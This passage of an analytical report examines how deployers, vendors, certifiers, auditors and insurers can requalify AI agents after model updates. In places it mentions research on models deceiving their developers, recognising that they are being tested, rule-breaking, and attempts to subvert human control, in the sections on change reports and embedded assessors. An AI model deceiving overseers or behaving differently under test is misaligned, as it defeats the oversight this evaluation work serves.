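The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, moved their start date for uses such as hiring and education from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

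Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt as long as their design does not change significantly. Suppose an agent vendor launches a recruiting agent in November 2027, and the model vendor retires its model the following summer. If authorities treat the forced swap as a significant design change, the agent loses its exemption, and the model vendor's retirement schedule determines when the agent vendor must comply. An exempt vendor would also have a reason to keep an old model as long as possible, even if a newer one was safer.

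### US guidance for banks

American banks have tested purchased models for longer than most companies, but the latest guidance from their regulators leaves out agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011. In a footnote, they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to use their own risk management to determine the right controls. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

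The guidance covers older kinds of model and treats a vendor's product much like a bank's own. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product and understand its design, data and performance. The regulators accept that vendors may keep their code, data and methods secret, so the bank should also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. The bank should document and evaluate any adjustment it makes for its own business.

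If a bank needs a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends telling those affected about the model's limitations and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. A deployer whose vendor has retired the old version is in the same position and could follow this advice by setting an interim level of autonomy.

The guidance fits an updated agent less well in other respects. Sharma, writing two months before the change, argued that periodic validation relies on a model staying the same between reviews, whereas an AI system can change materially without formal redevelopment. He recommended adding continuous monitoring and controls on how a bank uses the system. The regulators put off the question of how to do this when they excluded agents. The accounting firm KPMG reported that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic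 ones.

### What contracts promise

Outside regulated fields, a deployer's rights depend mostly on its contracts. Model vendors promise notice in their retirement policies and usually recommend a replacement when they announce a retirement, but the deployer has to find out whether the replacement does the same job.

Agent vendors are caught between the model vendor and the customer. Capellari and Zimmerhansl (2026), in *AI Model Updates Are Now a Board Level Revenue Risk*, warn that technology companies without suitable contracts absorb risks they don't control. Their employer, the research firm Gartner, recommends in *AI Model Updates* (2026) that such companies pass the risk on through contracts stating that "behavioral drift", a gap between how an AI system behaved in tests and how it behaves in use, is natural to AI and not a breach of warranty. It also recommends that the contracts set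 separate liability caps for autonomous decisions, allow related costs to be renegotiated and require customers to have people check high-risk work.

This is partly reasonable, since no agent vendor can promise identical behaviour from a model it rents, and the customer is better placed to judge individual cases. But the proposed wording covers upgrades the vendor chose as well as faults it could not have foreseen, and a customer can't watch for the effects of an update it hasn't heard about. Liability caps also give vendors less reason to test. A vendor that could owe at most $10,000 in total has little financial reason to spend $50,000 on tests, even if they would save its customers $1 million.

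Gartner recommends that the same companies test the outcomes of their AI systems continuously. It admits that such tests are reactive, because they detect a problem only after the system has made decisions. The vendor could detect some problems earlier by testing the new model before release, and a contract could protect the vendor only if it had done this testing.

A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for these terms:

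- The vendor names the exact model version behind each result and never redirects a pinned request without consent.
- The old and new versions stay available together for at least the deployer's requalification time, even if that is longer than the vendor's usual notice period.
- The vendor supplies a change report on or before the day the new version becomes available.
- The vendor warns all affected customers promptly when one of them finds a serious new failure.
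- Drift is not a breach in itself, but failing to disclose a known change is.

An agent vendor can't promise all of this unless its own supplier does. It can still promise to pin the model, to tell customers before it changes the harness, and to pass on any warning it receives.

### What a change report should contain

A change report should help the deployer decide what to retest first. Vendors already publish some of the information for such a report in release notes, which mostly list changes to a product's features and settings, and in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results.

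| Contents | How the deployer uses it | What vendors provide now |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, start date, redirects and fallback models | To start a new record on the right day and credit results to the right model | Usually available, sometimes at short notice |
| Changed settings, formats, costs and delays | To repair the harness before testing | Release notes cover much of this |
| Fixes and new failures on the same cases, by kind of task | To choose which task classes to test most deeply | System cards mostly give average scores |
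| How much the old version's results vary between identical runs | To separate new failures from noise | Seldom given by kind of task |
| Rates of rule-breaking in both versions, and signs that either suspected a test | To decide which limits the harness needs | Available for some behaviours, as with Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5 and 5.2 |
| Changes to prompts, tools, safeguards and servers | To find causes outside the model | Patchy |
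| Known failure modes, and kinds of work the vendor did not test | To avoid mistaking a lack of tests for good results | Known problems appear more often than gaps in testing |
| Access to both versions and a sample of the test cases | To check the vendor's results | Both versions are often available for a time, but many test cases stay private |

In a useful entry, the vendor might report that, on 10,000 customer-service cases, the new version fixed 310 errors and made 120 new ones, 70 of them on orders with both a discount and a refund. The vendor might add that when it ran the old version twice, 40 cases passed the first time and failed the second. A deployer could conclude that about a third of the new failures may be noise, and that it should start its own testing with discounted orders. An average score would show only a gain of 1.9 percentage points.

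A change report must cover more than the model, because a change to the harness can also make things worse, as happened with the Guardian component of Codex. Schnurr proposes that regulators sort changes into four groups: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and human oversight. The same groups would suit a change report. The model vendor could complete the part on the model, the agent vendor most of the parts on the surrounding system and safeguards, and the deployer the part on human oversight.

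Vendors will object to publishing this much. If they release their test cases, later models may learn them in training, which would make them useless as tests. A list of new failures could also help attackers. Vendors could address both concerns by publishing only counts and showing customers a rotating sample of cases under a confidentiality agreement. Article 25 also protects trade secrets, and a deployer doesn't need to know how a vendor trained a model to learn where it now fails.

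The report should carry a date and a contact for corrections, because deployers will find failures that the vendor missed. If the vendor added deployers' confirmed findings each week, companies that upgrade later, such as those that skip a few releases, would benefit from other customers' experience. This would take the vendor little work.

### Deployers with few cases

Testing for 200 hours would take one employee five weeks. A small business may also have too few cases to test an agent well, however much it spends. A shop that handles five cases a day collects only 900 during a version's 180-day life. Even if it reviews all of them and finds no failures, it can't rule out a failure rate below about one in 300.

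Small deployers also have little power to change a large vendor's contract. The AI Act allows the AI Office to publish free, voluntary contract terms for companies that supply components of high-risk systems, and smaller buyers could ask for those terms. The 2026 amendments also extend some of the Act's simplified paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones. This makes complying cheaper, but the shop still needs the same number of clean cases.

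The agent vendor can supply the missing numbers by combining its customers' results. Suppose 200 small shops use the same refund agent, and each spends about 75 minutes reviewing 15 randomly chosen cases after an update. If none of the 3,000 cases contains a failure, the shops have ruled out an average failure rate above 0.1%. A shop working alone would have needed 250 hours to review that many cases. The cases have to be reasonably independent, though, and several shops may have received the same unusual request.

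An average across shops can hide a shop where the agent works badly. If the agent failed in 20% of cases at one shop and never at the other 199, the average would be 0.1%. The 15 local cases help because 14 clean ones are enough to rule out a 20% failure rate at that shop. Ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 clean cases, or 12 days at five a day. A shop with unusual products or return rules should do that longer check before it stops approving refunds. Any shop that finds a failure should report it to the agent vendor and keep approving refunds until it knows the cause.

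## Requalification by outside assessors, certifiers and insurers

An agent vendor that pools its customers' results still chooses which tests to run and what to publish. A deployer that doubts the vendor's candour may prefer an assessor that does not sell agents.

Suppose an updated agent should fail a test but has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the vendor runs the test ten times in private, it has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to show customers. An outside assessor has less reason to report only the pass, and can disclose how many attempts the agent needed. It can also keep its test cases from the developer so they don't end up in the next model's training data. Many deployers can use the same result, but, as with a vendor's shared tests, it helps only those whose work resembles the test cases.

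### A certificate for an agent's autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. It applies to one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) and one working environment.

The developer applies by giving the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The autonomy case resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It lists objectives, gives evidence that the agent meets them, and defines where the argument holds. For a consultant-level agent, the developer would try to show that the agent stops for direction when it should and never works more independently than that.

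The issuer then runs its own private evaluations. If the agent meets the objectives, the developer receives a certificate and stores it with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it. If not, the issuer asks for a revised agent or a revised case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company.

If a certifier sets no limit on resubmissions, a developer could keep applying until its agent passes by luck. The developer also learns something about the private tests from each failure. The certifier could reduce both problems by using new test cases each time and raising the pass mark for repeat applicants.

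The certificate also limits how independently the agent acts, but doesn't cover whether its decisions are right. For example, an agent that always asks before paying a refund may still propose the wrong refunds.

The specification includes the model, so replacing the model means renewing the certificate, perhaps by the quicker route for minor updates. How much the issuer needs to retest depends on whether the harness or the model's own judgement keeps the agent at its autonomy level.

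Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required success rate, a person becomes more involved each round, first approving or rejecting its actions, then also giving advice, until the agent passes. The least help it needs determines its level. A better model could therefore move an agent from the approver level to the observer level without anyone loosening its permissions. The issuer would have to distinguish how much help the agent needs from how much freedom its developer has given it. Feng and colleagues offer the method as an early idea and report no trials.

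### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most existing outside assessment concerns models and the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outsiders examined areas such as long-running autonomous work, deception and cyberattacks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors should work inside the company developing a model, because testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

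Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

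METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

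OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published details of their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
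|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of sensitive findings, no veto | Apollo may explain the limits of its work publicly | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

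Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part. But Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but considers the assessors credible and welcomes the work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

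Deployers can learn from these projects. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, for example, deployers should give less weight to a good result on those tests when they set the harness's limits. But none of the assessors will find out whether a particular shop's agent still pays the right refunds.

### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, so the auditors may start work before they know exactly what to audit against.

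Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had raised a deeper version of this problem in September. She points out that AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. AI auditors will have to help work out the rules as they go, whereas financial auditors can rely on accounting rules that took decades to develop.

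An audit of a vendor can stay relevant through several model releases, because the vendor's release process may change more slowly than its models. A deployer could reasonably trust a new version a little more if auditors had found that the vendor investigates failures and delays releases when tests go badly. Such a finding is a reason to raise the prior belief that an update is no worse, which reduces the number of new cases needed under the formula of Zhao and colleagues, but the audit doesn't supply any of those cases.

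### Certificates for agents on the market

The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to what a deployer needs, because it applies to agents as vendors sell them. Its sponsor, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance. Under the version in force in early 2026, a certificate lasts a year, with technical tests at least every quarter. A company must also test a change before release if its own policy requires formal approval for that change.

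That last rule leaves the agent vendor to decide whether a model swap counts. A deployer relying on the certificate should therefore ask to see the vendor's list of changes that need approval, and check when the last test was run and with which model.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published an Agentic Trust Framework in early 2026 for organisations that manage their own agents. It has four levels named after job grades, from intern to principal, and an agent moves up based on criteria such as performance, security testing and incident record. Deployers apply this method of earned autonomy themselves, so it involves no outside judgement unless they hire someone to check the results.

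Other certificates cover how an organisation manages AI. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) mentions ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard against which independent bodies can certify a company. A certified company could still deploy a bad update, though it should have a process for noticing it.

| What the assessor examines | Examples | What a model swap does to the result |
|---|---|---|
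| A model | Tests of GPT-5 before its release | The result describes the old model only |
| A company | Embedded assessors, the agreed auditors, ISO/IEC 42001 | Much of it may still hold, but it says little about the new version |
| An agent as sold | AIUC-1 | The model's part of the evidence needs retesting |
| An agent in its working environment | The proposed autonomy certificate | The certificate needs renewal |

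### What insurers cover

An insurer has a stronger reason than most assessors to assess an agent accurately, because it pays when an agent it has insured causes a loss. A deployer may already have several insurance policies that could apply to an agent's mistakes, but many predate agents and their wording varies.

| Type of policy | An agent's error that it might cover | What to ask before a model change |
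|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | A client loses money after the agent gives wrong advice | Does the policy exclude work done by AI? |
| Cyber | An attacker tricks the agent into releasing customer data | Does it cover harm that involves no attack? |
| General liability | The agent's instructions lead to an injury | Has the insurer added an exclusion for generative AI? |
| AI performance | The agent's accuracy falls below an agreed level | Which model version set that level? |

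Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (Financial Times, May 2025) describes a policy from the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

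A model swap makes such a promise harder to interpret. If the old version achieved 95% and the new one starts at 85%, the deployer might call that a decline in the insured agent, while the insurer might say it never agreed to insure the new one. The contract has to settle this, for example by covering only a named version, any version that passes an agreed test, or all updates at a higher price. Its wording also determines whether a deployer must report a swap during the policy period, and a deployer that misreads it could lose its cover just when the risk of new failures is highest.

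A model update could change the price of insuring an agent a lot. An agent that handles 40 cases a day handles 14,600 a year. If it fails in 0.1% of them, at an average loss of $500, its errors cost about $7,300 a year. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, they cost $73,000. An insurer with 1,000 such customers can't count on good updates at some to offset bad ones at others, because they may all move to the same model in the same month. If that model had the 1% failure rate, the extra losses would come to about $66 million a year.

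Insurers could also learn about rare disasters faster than anyone else. An agent that deletes live data once in 10,000 cases would do so about once every 250 days at a deployer handling 40 cases a day, but about four times a day across 1,000 such deployers. If deployers reported each loss promptly, along with the model version, the insurer could warn the rest within days. It would learn much less about small errors. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the insurer would not hear about a wrong $500 refund, or about a customer whom the agent wrongly refused unless that customer sued. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that an agent does ordinary work well.

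### Whether assessors can keep up with releases

Timed retests fit badly with model updates. Suppose a certifier tests an agent every $T$ days, on dates unrelated to model releases, and the deployer keeps each version for $L$ days. The average share of a version's life that passes before its first test is

$$1 - \frac{L}{2T} \;\text{ if } L \le T, \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T}{2L} \;\text{ if } L > T$$

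| Version life | Tests every 91 days | Tests once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 57 days (every Opus release in 2026) | 69% | 92% |
| 180 days | 25% | 75% |
| 365 days | 12% | 50% |

A deployer that adopts every Opus release would retire 37% of its versions before they had a quarterly test, or 84% before they had an annual one. The remedy is to test each new model in shadow mode before switching to it. A certifier can then use its quarterly tests to find faults that appear between updates.

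Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 AI specialists, auditors and researchers about systems that change after assessment. They distinguish accidental changes, such as a shift in the data a system receives, from deliberate updates and from learning that continues by design. One of their examples is the software that the grocery service Instacart used to suggest replacement products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. Because nobody had updated the software, a certificate that lapses only when the model changes would have remained valid.

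They conclude that an AI certificate shouldn't have a fixed validity period, such as the maximum of three years for European data protection certificates. Instead, an assessor should set the period for each system and keep monitoring the system and its surroundings. But their interviewees said that continuous reassessment is expensive and that the assessor often has to retest the whole system after a change. The interviews date from 2022, before most companies had agents, and concern systems that their owners retrain themselves. Since then, tests have become more expensive to run and more things can change.

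METR's record gives some idea of how much one capable assessor can do. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine evaluation reports from 2025, some covering more than one model, but only two from 2026. The list includes one of Anthropic's five Opus releases from 2026 (Opus 5.5). METR put more of its effort into assessing whole companies, so the drop doesn't mean that it did less work.

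When the developer cooperates, an assessor can be quick. METR's reports on Opus 5.5 and GPT-5 are dated the same day as the models' releases. Without cooperation, the assessor has to wait for the release. METR published its results on DeepSeek-R1 on March 5, 2025, 44 days after the model came out.

Assessments of companies have taken longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the four weeks ending March 16. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 between that date and the report's publication in May. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15 and appeared 113 days later, on November 5. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might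 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Delays like these matter less for a judgement about a company than they would for a certificate on one version.

The models may also be changing more between assessments. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It also reports that the assessment, which covered one question at one company, took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks.

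Assessors could probably find enough people to cover a few large vendors at that rate, but covering every deployer would be much harder. Spending 40 hours on each of 10,000 agents after every Opus release would require about 1,400 full-time staff. Spending 200 hours on each of 200 widely sold agents would require about 140. The difference favours certifying the agent as sold and leaving each deployer to test its own cases.

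### Who pays the assessor

A certifier paid by the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient, because a company that fails the assessment may go to another certifier. METR avoids this by accepting no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on donors for the rest. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donations on that scale might fund a few assessments in the public interest, but probably not routine checks on thousands of commercial agents.

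An assessor that refuses fees can still have other ties to the company it assesses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He also objects to comparing METR with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The objection about authority is the strongest, since a voluntary assessor depends on the company's goodwill in a way that a government bank examiner does not. Still, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, which suggests that METR is willing to publish information the company may dislike.

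Deployers could pay for requalification themselves. If an outside test of a popular agent cost $200,000 per update, 1,000 deployers could split the cost at $200 each, and the assessor would answer to the people relying on the result. Some deployers would be tempted to wait for others to pay, so an industry association or an insurer might have to collect the money. The group should insist that the certificate name the exact model version and harness and lapse when either changes. A vendor would then have to give the assessor each new version before switching customers to it if it wanted their agents to keep their autonomy.
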